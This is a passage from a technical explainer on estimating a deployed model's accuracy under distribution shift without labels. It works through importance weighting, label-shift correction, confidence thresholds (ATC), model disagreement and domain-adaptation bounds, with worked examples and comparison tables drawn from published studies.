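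Say the model gets 20 of those 100 wrong and errs on 10% of the rest. The estimated deployment error is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 10% = 14%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, compared with 0.6 points for the unweighted evaluation error. One more mistake among the 100 examples would raise the estimate by 0.4 points. Labelling a few hundred more images from this scanner would help far more than labelling thousands more from the others, which would hardly narrow the margin.

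The imprecision can be unlimited. Chen and colleagues cite a shift between two bell curves for which the weights have infinite variance. This happens, for instance, when both curves have the same centre and the deployment curve is more than about 1.42 times as wide as the evaluation curve. Inputs far from the centre are then rare in the evaluation data but have very large weights, so an estimate can look stable for a long time only because none of these inputs has appeared yet.

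A common fix is to clip the weights at some maximum, which reduces the estimate's variance but biases it. If the team caps the scanner's weight at 10 and rescales all the weights to average 1, the scanner's share of the total weight falls from 40% to 14%, and the estimated error falls from 14% to 11.4%. Chen and colleagues regard clipping as a heuristic that does not address the cause of the variance.

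### Inputs that the evaluation never contained

Now suppose the evaluation data include no images from this scanner. No evaluation example represents the 40% of deployment images that come from it, and every evaluation example gets a weight of 0.6. The weighted error is 0.6 × 10% = 6%, which would be correct only if the model made no mistakes on the new scanner's images.

Teams often rescale the weights to average 1, as Chen and colleagues do in their experiments. Every weight is then 1, so the estimate is 10%, the same as before deployment, and the effective sample size is 10,000, the highest it can be. Before rescaling, the weights averaged 0.6, which was a clue that something was missing. Rescaling removes that clue, and KLIEP never produces it because it holds the average at 1.

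The domain classifier could still find the new images, since it would give them a probability near 1 of coming from deployment. But the weights depend only on its output for evaluation inputs, so the team has to check its output for deployment inputs too. For estimates based on a model's confidence, *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* proposes a similar check that flags inputs too far from the training data. Flagging inputs doesn't reveal how many of them the model gets wrong. If the check flags 40% of inputs and the error rate on the rest is 10%, the model's overall error could be anywhere from 6% to 46%.

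Overlap can also fail because of a feature that doesn't affect the model's errors. Chen and colleagues give an example with two features. The first affects the model's performance and shifts moderately. The second is irrelevant, but lies between 0 and 1 in evaluation and between −1 and 0 in deployment. Every evaluation example then has a weight of zero, although weighting by the first feature alone would give the right answer. The stain at the tumour classifier's fifth hospital could have the same effect.

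In a simulation, Chen and colleagues added an irrelevant feature that every deployment example had but few evaluation examples did. As they made the feature rarer in the evaluation data, the error from using classifier-based weights grew until it exceeded the error from not adjusting.

### Weighting by chosen slices

Chen and colleagues' method, Mandoline, lets users choose what to weight by. Users write slicing functions, which are yes-or-no tests of an input, such as whether an image is blurry or a sentence contains the word "not". Mandoline then estimates weights from the test results alone, using a version of KLIEP. If users know that a slicing function is unreliable, they can also enter its error rate.

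The estimate is valid if the slices capture every change that affects the model's performance. Any relevant change they miss biases the estimate, and more data doesn't remove the bias. The weights are bounded, however, because there are only finitely many combinations of answers.

Chen and colleagues tested Mandoline on photographs of faces, online comments and pairs of sentences. For the sentence pairs, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from the other. They were trained on one collection of pairs and tested on a more varied one. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true accuracy on average, in percentage points.

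| Estimate | Faces | Comments | Sentence pairs, three answers | Sentence pairs, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation accuracy, unadjusted | 1.74 | 1.62 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Weights from a domain classifier | 0.53 | 0.03 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Weights from kernel mean matching | 1.76 | 1.25 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| Mandoline | 0.16 | 0.12 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

The first two tests favour Mandoline because Chen and colleagues created the shifts themselves and then used matching slices. For the faces, they raised the share of blurry images from 1% to 30% and used "blurry" as the only slice. For the comments, they changed how often particular groups of people were mentioned and sliced by those groups. Simple keyword rules for identifying these groups, such as looking for "man" or "male", worked about as well as human annotations.

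The sentence pairs are a harder test because nobody designed the shift. When Chen and colleagues merged the three possible answers into two, all the ordinary weighting methods gave worse estimates than the unweighted evaluation accuracy. Mandoline roughly halved the error. Its slices were based on the model's answer and how spread out the model's probabilities were.

The accuracy of Mandoline's estimate depends heavily on the choice of slices. In another experiment, the deployment data consisted of sentence pairs that share most of their words, and the correct answer for half of the pairs was "does not follow". Pairs of this kind with that answer were so rare in the original evaluation data that Chen and colleagues moved 1% of the deployment examples, with their labels, into the evaluation set. With one slice, for shared words, Mandoline's estimate was off by 16.9 points. Adding three more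 kinds of slice reduced the error to 5.9 points, and adding the output of a domain classifier as a further slice reduced it to 0.6. Chen and colleagues needed the deployment labels to measure these errors, so a team without those labels could not have told which estimate was the most accurate.

### Recalibrating confidence with weights

The weights can also correct a model's confidence. When a calibrated model gives patches a score of 85%, for example, 85% of them contain tumours. Suppose that two kinds of patch get this score and are equally common in evaluation, with tumours in 90% of the first kind and 80% of the second, so the score is right on average. If the second kind rises to 70% of these patches in deployment, the share with tumours falls to 83%, even though the rate within each kind is the same.

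PAPE (Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation), which Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, corrects for this in four steps:

1. Train a domain classifier and use the formula above to calculate a weight for each evaluation input.
2. Fit a function c that turns the model's scores into probabilities of the answer "yes", using the evaluation labels and these weights.
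3. Apply c to the model's scores on the deployment inputs.
4. Average the probability that each answer is right, which is c if the model answered yes and 1 − c if it answered no.

The result is an estimate of deployment accuracy. In the example, the weighted fit would turn a score of 85% into 83%. The deployed model doesn't change, because the team uses c only for monitoring. Białek and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by no more than the average calibration error left in deployment after the correction.

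*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) had already proposed fitting the calibration correction with density-ratio weights. In a simulation in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), a model started with an average calibration error of 0.023 under covariate shift. Recalibrating it without weights raised the error to 0.047, while recalibrating with weights reduced it to 0.017.

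Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on US census data, with five prediction tasks, 50 states and five types of model. They trained the models on 2015 data, used 2016 data as the labelled evaluation set and estimated performance on blocks of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. They measured how far off the estimates were in standard errors, where one standard error is the typical variation in accuracy between random samples of 2,000 people. Estimates were off by an average of 1.62 standard errors when they assumed that accuracy hadn't changed, 1.08 with recalibration but no weights, 1.04 with ordinary importance weighting and 0.97 with PAPE. Chance variation alone would put estimates off by about 0.8.

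PAPE's lead over importance weighting was consistent but small. For a model that is right 80% of the time, one standard error is about 0.9 points, so the two methods' average errors differ by less than a tenth of a point. The lead was larger for blocks where performance had changed a lot, and also for the F1 score, which combines the share of true "yes" cases a model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. In the paper's 2024 version, Białek and colleagues also varied the block size from 100 to 5,000 people for one model. All the methods did worse on smaller blocks, and importance weighting declined the most.

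Averaging probabilities is less noisy than averaging right and wrong answers. Białek and colleagues prove that PAPE's variance is never higher than that of importance weighting when the inputs haven't shifted. But they assume the recalibration is exact, and in practice a team has to learn it from the same labels. In the scanner example, PAPE would still depend mainly on 100 labelled images to cover 40% of deployment.

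Like other weighting methods, this one fails under concept shift or without overlap. Białek and colleagues say that it works best on data with few dimensions, which describes the census tables but not tissue images. Several of them work at NannyML, which develops monitoring software, so independent comparisons would be useful. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, tested other estimators on synthetic data with covariate shift. Simply averaging the model's confidence often beat more complex methods, but the best estimator depended heavily on the case.

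### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the weights depend on the correct label rather than the input: w(y) = q(y)/p(y). The team then has to estimate only one weight per class, instead of one for every possible image. But it can't find q(y) by counting labels, because the deployment data is unlabelled.

The 2018 paper by Lipton, Wang and Smola that introduced black-box shift detection also gives a way to find these weights, called black-box shift estimation. It uses the model's confusion matrix. In the A/B evaluation data, the model answers yes on 50% of inputs, made up of 45% where yes is correct and 5% where no is correct. It answers no on the other 50%, made up of 10% where yes is correct and 40% where no is correct. In deployment it answers yes 30% of the time and no 70% of the time. Label shift multiplies each correct-yes entry by w(yes) and each correct-no entry by w(no),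 so

0.45 · w(yes) + 0.05 · w(no) = 0.30

0.10 · w(yes) + 0.40 · w(no) = 0.70

The solution is w(yes) ≈ 0.49 and w(no) ≈ 1.63. Applying these weights to the two kinds of mistake gives an error rate of 10% × 0.49 + 5% × 1.63 ≈ 13%, which matches the label-shift error found earlier for this example.

With more classes, the method solves one equation per class. The model can be inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as its answers still distinguish the classes. If they barely do, a small sampling error can cause a large error in the estimate. For example, if a model answers yes to 55% of yes cases and 45% of no cases, a 1-percentage-point rise in the share of yes cases raises its share of yes answers by only 0.1 points. A 1-point sampling error in the share of yes answers would therefore shift the estimated share of yes cases by 10 points.

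The method also needs a fixed list of classes. If the correct answer is a number, such as the days a patient will spend in hospital, the team has to estimate w(y) over a range of values. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) calls estimating this ratio without deployment labels "a daunting task".

Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, estimate w(y) in stages. They start with a guess and put it into one of their earlier estimators, which can estimate averages over the deployment population even if the guess is wrong, though a bad guess makes the result noisy. One such average is the share of patients who stay about five days. Estimating this share for each length of stay gives a better estimate of w(y), which replaces the guess. They show that, when the datasets are large, one such improvement is enough for the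 final estimates to reach the lowest variance possible for a broad class of estimators. Their results still depend on label shift holding.

### When answers and a few features shift together

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes a weaker assumption, sparse joint shift. It allows the correct answers and a small set of features to change together in any way, as long as the distribution of the remaining features, given the answer and that set, stays the same. Label shift is the special case in which this set is empty. The assumption also covers covariate shift driven by only a few features.

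For example, suppose a new variant of a virus infects older people more often, but an infected older person has the same symptoms as before. Covariate shift does not hold because the chance of infection given someone's age and symptoms has changed, and label shift does not hold because infected people are now older on average. But label shift does hold within each age group, so a team that knew age was the feature involved could apply the confusion-matrix correction to each group separately.

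Chen, Zaharia and Zou's method, SEES, also looks for the features involved in the shift. For each candidate set of features, one version weights the evaluation examples according to those features and the correct answer, choosing the weights that bring the evaluation data closest to the deployment data. It then picks the set with the best fit. The comparison uses only the inputs and the model's answers, so it needs no deployment labels.

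They simulated the virus example with real COVID-19 testing data. In the evaluation data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the simulated deployment data, they raised this to 50% of younger people and 80% of older people, and the model's accuracy changed by 15.5 points. SEES correctly identified age as the feature that had shifted and estimated a change of 16.7 points. Black-box shift estimation, which assumes label shift, estimated 26.3 points, and KLIEP, which assumes covariate shift, estimated 1.6. All three methods had the same data, and their estimates differed mostly because they made different assumptions.

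Chen, Zaharia and Zou built that shift to fit their assumption, so their tests on real shifts are more informative. They trained models on census data from one state and estimated their accuracy in another, and did the same across years with insurance data. The table gives the typical error in the estimated change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Method | Employment, between states | Income, between states | Insurance, between years |
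|---|---|---|---|
| SEES, version for continuous features | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| SEES, version for discrete features | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Black-box shift estimation | 5.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| KLIEP | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

SEES did best on all three datasets, though on the insurance data its discrete version was slightly behind black-box shift estimation. Its added flexibility makes it slightly worse than the method designed for label shift when only the labels shift, and its errors tend to grow as more features shift. The features that don't shift must also distinguish the possible answers well enough to determine the weights. In general, they don't if more than half of the features can shift, and different deployment distributions can then fit the same unlabelled data.

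### Weights for any kind of shift

Another option is to supplement the unlabelled data with weak information about the answers. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) estimates weights that depend on both the input and the answer, w(x, y) = q(x, y)/p(x, y), and so cover covariate, label and concept shift. The method needs two small batches of deployment inputs with different, known proportions of yes cases, but no labels for individual inputs.

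Kumagai and colleagues use the weights to train classifiers, but some simple algebra shows how much the two proportions can also tell a monitor. Suppose a tumour model answers yes on 50% of a batch in which 60% of patches contain tumour, and on 15% of a batch in which 10% do. Let t be the share of tumour patches that get a yes, and h the share of healthy patches that do:

0.6t + 0.4h = 0.50

0.1t + 0.9h = 0.15

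The solution is t = 78% and h = 8%, so the model misses 22% of tumour patches and wrongly flags 8% of healthy ones. This result doesn't depend on the evaluation data. It does require tumour patches to come from the same distribution in both batches, and healthy patches to do the same. Someone also has to find out the proportion of tumour patches in each batch.

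## Estimating accuracy from confidence and agreement

Importance weighting needs labelled evaluation examples that resemble the deployment inputs. An easier approach is to use the confidence the deployed model already produces for every input, or to compare its answers with those of a second model. These methods don't have to estimate how common each kind of input has become, but they rely on confidence or disagreement continuing to track errors after the shift.

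### Average confidence

A classifier usually gives each class a probability and answers with the most probable one. That highest probability is its confidence. If the model is calibrated on the deployment inputs, so that it gets 80% of its answers right when its confidence is 80%, its accuracy equals its average confidence:

predicted accuracy = average of maxⱼ fⱼ(x) over the deployment inputs

Here fⱼ(x) is the probability that the model gives to class j.

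However, developers can check calibration only on evaluation data. Suppose a model has 90% accuracy and 90% average confidence before release. In a new hospital, its average confidence falls to 85% while its accuracy falls to 70%. Average confidence reflects only five of the twenty points of lost accuracy, and a team that sees 85% has no way to tell that this estimate is too high.

The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. A number above 1 lowers the model's confidence in every answer but leaves the answers unchanged. Developers choose the number using the evaluation labels. When Garg and colleagues applied temperature scaling to a classifier of satellite images, the average-confidence estimate for later years was off by 12.8 points instead of 33.5. The estimate was still poor because a correction fitted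 to the old images may not suit the new ones. PAPE is designed to restore calibration with importance weights, which again require the old and new data to overlap.

### A threshold instead of an average

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed, replaces the average with a count. Write s(x) for a score that is higher when the model is more certain. ATC chooses a threshold t on the labelled evaluation data so that

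p(s(x) < t) = p(the model's answer is wrong)

and then applies the same threshold to the deployment inputs:

predicted deployment error = q(s(x) < t)

Suppose the model is right on 900 of 1,000 evaluation inputs. The team sorts the inputs by score and sets the threshold so that 100 fall below it, the same number the model got wrong. In deployment, 180 of 1,000 inputs fall below the threshold, so the predicted error rate is 18%.

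The score can be the model's confidence or its negative entropy, Σ fⱼ(x) log fⱼ(x), which also reflects how the remaining probability is spread. Probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% have a higher negative entropy than 60%, 20% and 20%, although the confidence is 60% in both cases. With two classes, both scores rank the inputs identically and so give the same estimate. Temperature scaling doesn't change that ranking, so uniform overconfidence doesn't affect the estimate.

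ATC doesn't require every answer below the threshold to be wrong. Some will be right, and some wrong answers will lie above it. What matters is that the two groups are the same size:

true error − predicted error = share wrong above the threshold − share right below it

The choice of threshold makes the right-hand side zero on the evaluation data. ATC assumes that it stays zero in deployment, and the identification result implies that every such method must make an assumption of this kind. Suppose 70 of the 180 low-scoring deployment answers are right. If the model also gets 70 high-scoring answers wrong, the estimate of 18% is exact. If it gets 150 of them wrong, the true error is 26%, but the unlabelled data look the same in both cases.

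### How close the estimates came

Garg and colleagues trained image classifiers and fine-tuned language models, then compared each estimate with the true accuracy on shifted data. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the shifted data included sketches, newly collected photographs and 95 corrupted versions of the dataset (19 kinds of corruption at five strengths). The BREEDS datasets group ImageNet's classes into broader categories, so researchers can train a model on some classes in a category and test it on others.

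The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in percentage points, after temperature scaling. ATC uses negative entropy here.

| Deployment data | Average confidence | Disagreement of two models | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, new photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 13.1 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, new photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
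| ImageNet, corrupted | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images, later years | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Cell images, other experimental batches | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Product reviews, new reviewers | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments, by group mentioned | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| BREEDS Living-17, familiar members | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| BREEDS Living-17, new members | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
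| BREEDS Nonliving-26, new members | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC came closest in every row, but an estimate that is off by 11 or 18 points would be useless to most teams. Its accuracy also depends on the choice of score. On corrupted ImageNet images, ATC was off by only 2.5 points with plain confidence, about half its error with negative entropy, but a team without deployment labels wouldn't know which score to prefer.

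ATC did less well in a later comparison. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it on many of the same datasets, but with models saved at several points during training. ATC with negative entropy was off by 14.2 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 3.9 in the earlier tests. On digits, ATC was off by 13.8 points and average confidence by only 2.0, whereas ATC had been the more accurate of the two in the earlier tests. The two studies also used different networks for the digits. A method's accuracy on one set of models is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, even when the datasets are the same.

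### When the threshold carries over

To explain why one threshold can work for many shifts, Garg and colleagues analyse a model with two features. One always indicates the correct label, with varying strength. The other is spurious and usually indicates the correct label too, but only because of a correlation in the training data. For the tumour classifier, the first might be cell shape and the second stain colour.

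Suppose, for example, that the reliable feature contributes between 0.2 and 2.2 units of evidence for the correct answer, with every value equally likely. The spurious feature adds 1 when it helps and subtracts 1 when it misleads. The classifier is wrong when the total is negative, and its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero.

When the spurious feature helps, the total is at least 1.2 and the answer is always right. When it misleads, the total lies between −0.8 and 1.2, and 40% of those answers are wrong. A threshold 0.4 from zero also selects 40% of the misleading cases, half of them wrong and half right, and none of the cases where the feature helps.

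If the spurious feature misleads on 10% of evaluation inputs, the error is 4% and 4% of inputs fall below the threshold. If it misleads on 50% of deployment inputs, both figures rise to 20%. ATC's estimate is exact because the shift changes only how often the feature misleads and leaves the cases within each group unchanged.

Garg and colleagues prove this for any linear classifier that gives the reliable feature positive weight. The estimate's precision depends on how many evaluation examples contain a misleading cue. With 10,000 examples, a tenth of them misleading, they guarantee that the estimate is within about 7 points of the true accuracy with 95% probability. Average confidence and disagreement both fail in this setting. Importance weighting by confidence can work, but the result depended on how they divided the confidences into bins.

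The same analysis also predicts that ATC can underestimate error. Suppose strong reliable evidence disappears in deployment, so that the cell-shape feature contributes only 0.2 to 1.2 units. Misleading cases now have totals between −0.8 and 0.2. The classifier gets 80% of them wrong, but only 60% fall below the threshold. If half of all inputs are misleading, ATC predicts an error of 30%, but the true error is 40%. Inputs from a category absent from the training data may cause a similar problem, since the cases themselves have changed as well as their proportions.

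### Agreement between separately trained models

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues proposed estimating error by training the same kind of model twice on the same data, with a different random start or order of examples. The predicted error is the share of deployment inputs on which the two models disagree. This doubles the compute needed for training.

It may seem odd that disagreement could equal error, since both models can be wrong together. The result depends on calibration across many training runs. Take the patches that 80% of trained models would call tumour and 20% healthy. Two randomly chosen models disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of them. If 80% of these patches really contain tumour, a randomly chosen model is wrong on

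0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

The models' average error equals the rate at which two of them disagree, as long as their votes match the true class frequencies. When 80% of the models label each patch in a group as tumour, two models drawn independently at random disagree on 32% of the patches on average. If 80% of the patches do contain tumour, the average error is also 32%. If only half of them contain tumour in a new hospital, the error rises to 50% while the disagreement stays at 32%. Jiang and colleagues' equality therefore requires the models' votes to be calibrated on the deployment data, which nobody can check without labels.

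In Garg and colleagues' tests, disagreement between two models often gave better accuracy estimates than average confidence on photographs, but its estimates were off by about 17 to 18 points on online comments and product reviews. The two language models in each pair started from the same pretrained model, so they presumably made many of the same mistakes.

Across many neural networks, accuracy after a shift often increases linearly with accuracy before it. *Agreement-on-the-line* (2022), by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, found that when this holds, agreement between pairs of networks follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a team can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate deployment accuracy from evaluation accuracy.

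For example, suppose three pairs of models agree on 90%, 92% and 94% of evaluation inputs and on 70%, 74% and 78% of deployment inputs. Leaving aside a rescaling of the percentages that the method uses, the line is

deployment = 2 × evaluation − 110

A model with 93% evaluation accuracy then has an estimated deployment accuracy of 76%. Each pair of models gives one point, so a single pair can't determine a line. Three models give three points, the minimum for checking whether they fall on a line, but a convincing check takes many more.

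The estimate fails when the models' accuracies don't follow a line. The tumour classifier seems a poor candidate for this method, because changing only the random seed greatly changed its accuracy in the fifth hospital, and results from the other hospitals did not reliably predict which runs would do well there. Baek and colleagues also found that the agreement pattern seems to hold only for neural networks.

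### Confident mistakes that all the models share

Confidence and agreement can fail together. In the two-feature example, a second model could give the spurious feature a weight of 0.9 instead of 1. When the feature is misleading on half the inputs, the models err on 20% and 17.5% of them but disagree on only 2.5%. ATC still estimates both models' accuracy exactly.

Suppose the spurious feature is three times as strong in deployment, as if the new hospital used a much darker stain. It still points to the wrong class on half the inputs, but it now always outweighs the reliable feature. Both models get all of those inputs wrong, and their confidence on them never falls below their thresholds. ATC therefore predicts an error of 0% and the models never disagree, although the true error is 50%. The first model's average confidence rises from 86% to 91% while its accuracy falls from 96% to 50%.

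Training more models of the same kind would not help, because each would learn the same misleading correlation. Some later methods therefore deliberately train models to disagree. A test on the inputs might detect the darker stain, but it would give the same result even if the models ignored colour.

The BREEDS results are consistent with this weakness, though they don't prove it. On new members of the Nonliving-26 categories, the accuracy estimates from average confidence and from disagreement were each off by almost 30 points, so adding a second model barely helped.

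### A threshold that did not carry over

A threshold can also fail while the scores still rank inputs in roughly the right order. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) studied models that answer questions about video as it arrives. They trained a probe, a linear classifier on a model's internal activations, to predict whether the frames so far contain the evidence needed to answer.

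A probe fitted on 3,059 stretches of video, 69% of which contained the evidence, was applied unchanged to a different benchmark, where only 13% of 3,913 stretches contained it. The probe still ranked the stretches fairly well, scoring a stretch with the evidence above one without it 75% of the time, compared with 83% for a probe fitted on the new benchmark. But it put 99% of the new stretches above the old threshold, so its accuracy was 0.14, against 0.87 with a threshold chosen on the new data.

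An accuracy of 0.87 is unimpressive here, because always answering "not enough evidence" would score the same. The old threshold still failed, since anyone using it would have reported that 99% of the stretches had evidence, when only 13% did. Adjusting the threshold with eight labelled videos brought accuracy back to 0.86 or 0.87, but a different rule for choosing it from the same number of videos reached only 0.70.

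This bears on ATC's assumption but doesn't test ATC directly, because ATC predicts whether answers are correct and sets its threshold by matching an error rate. ATC counts the inputs on one side of that threshold to make its estimate, so the estimate can be wrong if the scores shift as a whole, even when they still rank the inputs well.

### Bringing in an outside model

If all the models trained on the same data share a mistake, a model with different training might not. Li and colleagues' method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction (FRAP), uses a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data for many purposes. They tried CLIP and SigLIP, which score how well an image matches a written description. FRAP works in four steps:

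1. Rescale the foundation model's scores so that its probabilities on the deployment images are as close as possible, on average, to the deployed model's.
2. Average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Multiply the deployed model's probability for each class by the averaged probability, and add up the products to get a score.
4. Set a threshold on the evaluation data as in ATC, and count the deployment images below it.

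Suppose the deployed model gives an image a 90% chance of being a cat and a 10% chance of being a dog. The score is 0.75 if CLIP gives 70% to cat, but 0.61 if CLIP gives 70% to dog. Disagreement from an outside model can therefore lower the score of a confident prediction below the threshold.

Over 18 test sets, FRAP with CLIP misestimated accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, compared with 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for COTT, the best earlier method in the comparison. But FRAP did worse than ATC on half of the sets. On BREEDS, it was off by 5 to 7 points on the test sets where ATC with plain confidence was off by 10 to 11, and by 7 to 9 points on the other four, where ATC was off by 5 to 7. An outside model seems to help most where the deployed model's own confidence is most misleading, but a team without labels can't easily tell when that is the case.

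Li and colleagues also replaced the foundation model with random probabilities. The average error rose only to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's. They present this as robustness, but it also means that much of FRAP's performance doesn't come from the foundation model's knowledge. The learned rescaling in the first step isn't clearly an improvement either. With SigLIP, it gave an average error of 7.3 points, against 5.7 with a fixed scale.

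FRAP also depends on the foundation model being accurate in the deployed model's domain, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. CLIP was trained on many ordinary photographs, so it can plausibly correct an animal classifier. It is less likely to recognise a tumour in an unfamiliar stain, and if it makes the same mistake as the deployed model, the score stays high.

### Evaluators that learn from other models

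Another approach is to predict a model's accuracy on a dataset from that dataset's distance to the training data. A team collects many labelled datasets with different shifts, measures each one's distance and the model's accuracy on it, and fits a formula that predicts accuracy from distance.

Garg and colleagues found that such a formula may not transfer. On BREEDS, they fitted a line relating the fall in average confidence to accuracy, using shifted images of subclasses seen in training, and then applied it to unseen subclasses. For Living-17, the line reduced the error of the confidence-based estimate from 24.3 to 13.7 points, while ATC, which used no labels from shifted data, had an error of 10.1. For Nonliving-26, the line was slightly more accurate than ATC, with an error of 18.1 points against 19.4.

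*Learning to Evaluate* (Pham, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) introduced MetaEvaluator, which learns from many models as well as many datasets. It covers image classification and translating questions into SQL, a database language. Pham and colleagues generated about 2.5 million images and 3.4 million SQL examples, and drew 30,000 labelled test sets from them. For each model and test set, they calculated three distances between the model's internal outputs on its training data and on the test set. A small network predicts accuracy from those distances and a short list of numbers describing the model. For a new model, the researchers adjust only that list, using labelled test sets, and then predict accuracy on the unlabelled deployment data.

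MetaEvaluator's estimates were off by an average of 3.7 points on SQL and 3.8 on images. For five language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, it had access only to their text, and its error averaged 4.7 points. ATC was off by 17.5 to 17.9 points in the same tests. Setting up a new model took one or two minutes, compared with about three hours for methods that retrain.

The comparison with ATC is uneven, because MetaEvaluator uses the new model's accuracy on labelled, shifted test sets and ATC does not. Two simpler methods that average the model's accuracy on the most similar labelled sets are a fairer comparison, and their estimates were off by about 10 points. Some of the printed results need checking, because both of these simpler methods have exactly the same average error on images as on SQL, and the average given for another baseline is higher than all five figures it summarises.

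Distances also share a limitation with shift tests, because they measure how far the inputs have moved but not whether they have become harder to classify. A learned evaluator can predict accuracy correctly only if past shifts of that size usually had the same effect. For the tumour classifier, the team would need many labelled sets of tissue images with realistic shifts. Pham and colleagues made their sets by editing images and using CLIP to check that the label still applied, but that check would be hard to trust for tumours.

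## Training adapted models to check the deployed one

A second model is a better check on the deployed one if it has also learned from the new inputs. Unsupervised domain adaptation can produce such a model. If the adapted model is accurate in deployment, its disagreements with the deployed model point to errors. But nobody can measure that accuracy without deployment labels.

The labelled data for adaptation can include the original training set. Evaluation examples used to train the checking model can't also give a fair measure of its error.

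### A bound on the error in the new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that underlies much of this work. Let H be the set of models that a training method can produce. For every model h in H,

deployment error of h ≤ evaluation error of h + D + λ

The evaluation error comes from the labelled data.

D measures how much the evaluation and deployment inputs differ in ways that matter to models in H. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in H, between how often the two models disagree on evaluation inputs and how often they disagree on deployment inputs. The paper writes D as half the "HΔH-divergence". Measuring disagreement requires no labels.

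λ is the smallest combined error, evaluation plus deployment, that any single model in H achieves. Call that model h\*. Finding λ requires deployment labels.

Wherever h is wrong in deployment, either h\* is wrong too or the two disagree, so h's deployment error is at most h\*'s deployment error plus their rate of disagreement. That rate is at most D higher than in the evaluation data. In the evaluation data, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their evaluation errors. Adding these terms proves the bound: h's deployment error is at most its evaluation error plus D plus λ, where λ is the sum of h\*'s evaluation and deployment errors.

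In the A/B example, H contains four models, one for each way of answering A and B. Two models that differ only on type A disagree on 50% of evaluation inputs and 30% of deployment inputs, so D is 20 points. The deployed model's evaluation error is 15%. These two terms add up to 35% whatever has happened to the correct answers, but λ varies:

| What happened to the correct answers | λ | Bound | True deployment error |
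|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 15% + 17% = 32% | 67% | 17% |
| Label shift | 15% + 13% = 28% | 63% | 13% |
| Every A is now "no" and every B "yes" | 45% + 30% = 75% | 110% | 100% |

The bound is loose partly because λ includes errors that no model could avoid. Under covariate shift, the earlier cap based on total variation distance was 35%. But Ben-David and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate that distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The distance also counts every difference between the inputs, including differences that no model in H could respond to.

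A domain classifier can estimate D. The estimate is 1 minus the sum of the share of evaluation inputs that the classifier assigns to deployment and the share of deployment inputs that it assigns to evaluation. If it assigns every A to evaluation and every B to deployment, it is wrong on 50% of evaluation inputs and 30% of deployment inputs, which gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, or 20 points again. Strictly, the classifier has to be the best among rules of the form "these two models disagree here". Finding it is computationally intractable for most kinds of model, and a poor domain classifier underestimates D.

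The full theorem also adds a term for sampling error, which can be very large. Suppose H is the set of linear classifiers with nine features, which has a VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) of 10. With 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each setting, the sampling term is 57 points at 95% confidence. With a million, it is still 7, and neural networks are far more flexible than these classifiers. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) remark in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* that bounds of this type are usually vacuous in practice. The theorem has been more useful as a guide to training, because it identifies two quantities that a training method can try to reduce.

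### Domain-adversarial training

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), by Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, splits a network into three parts. A feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses those numbers to give an answer, and a domain classifier uses them to guess whether the input came from evaluation or deployment. The objective is

label loss − α × domain loss

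The label loss covers only the labelled inputs, while the domain loss covers both sets. Training adjusts the feature extractor and label predictor to minimise this expression, and the domain classifier to maximise it, which means minimising the classifier's own loss. The number α sets the weight of the domain loss.

Each training step works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of labelled inputs and a batch of deployment inputs through the feature extractor.
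2. Calculate the label loss on the labelled batch and the domain loss on both batches.
3. Adjust the label predictor to lower the label loss, and the domain classifier to lower the domain loss.
4. Adjust the feature extractor to lower the label loss and raise the domain loss.

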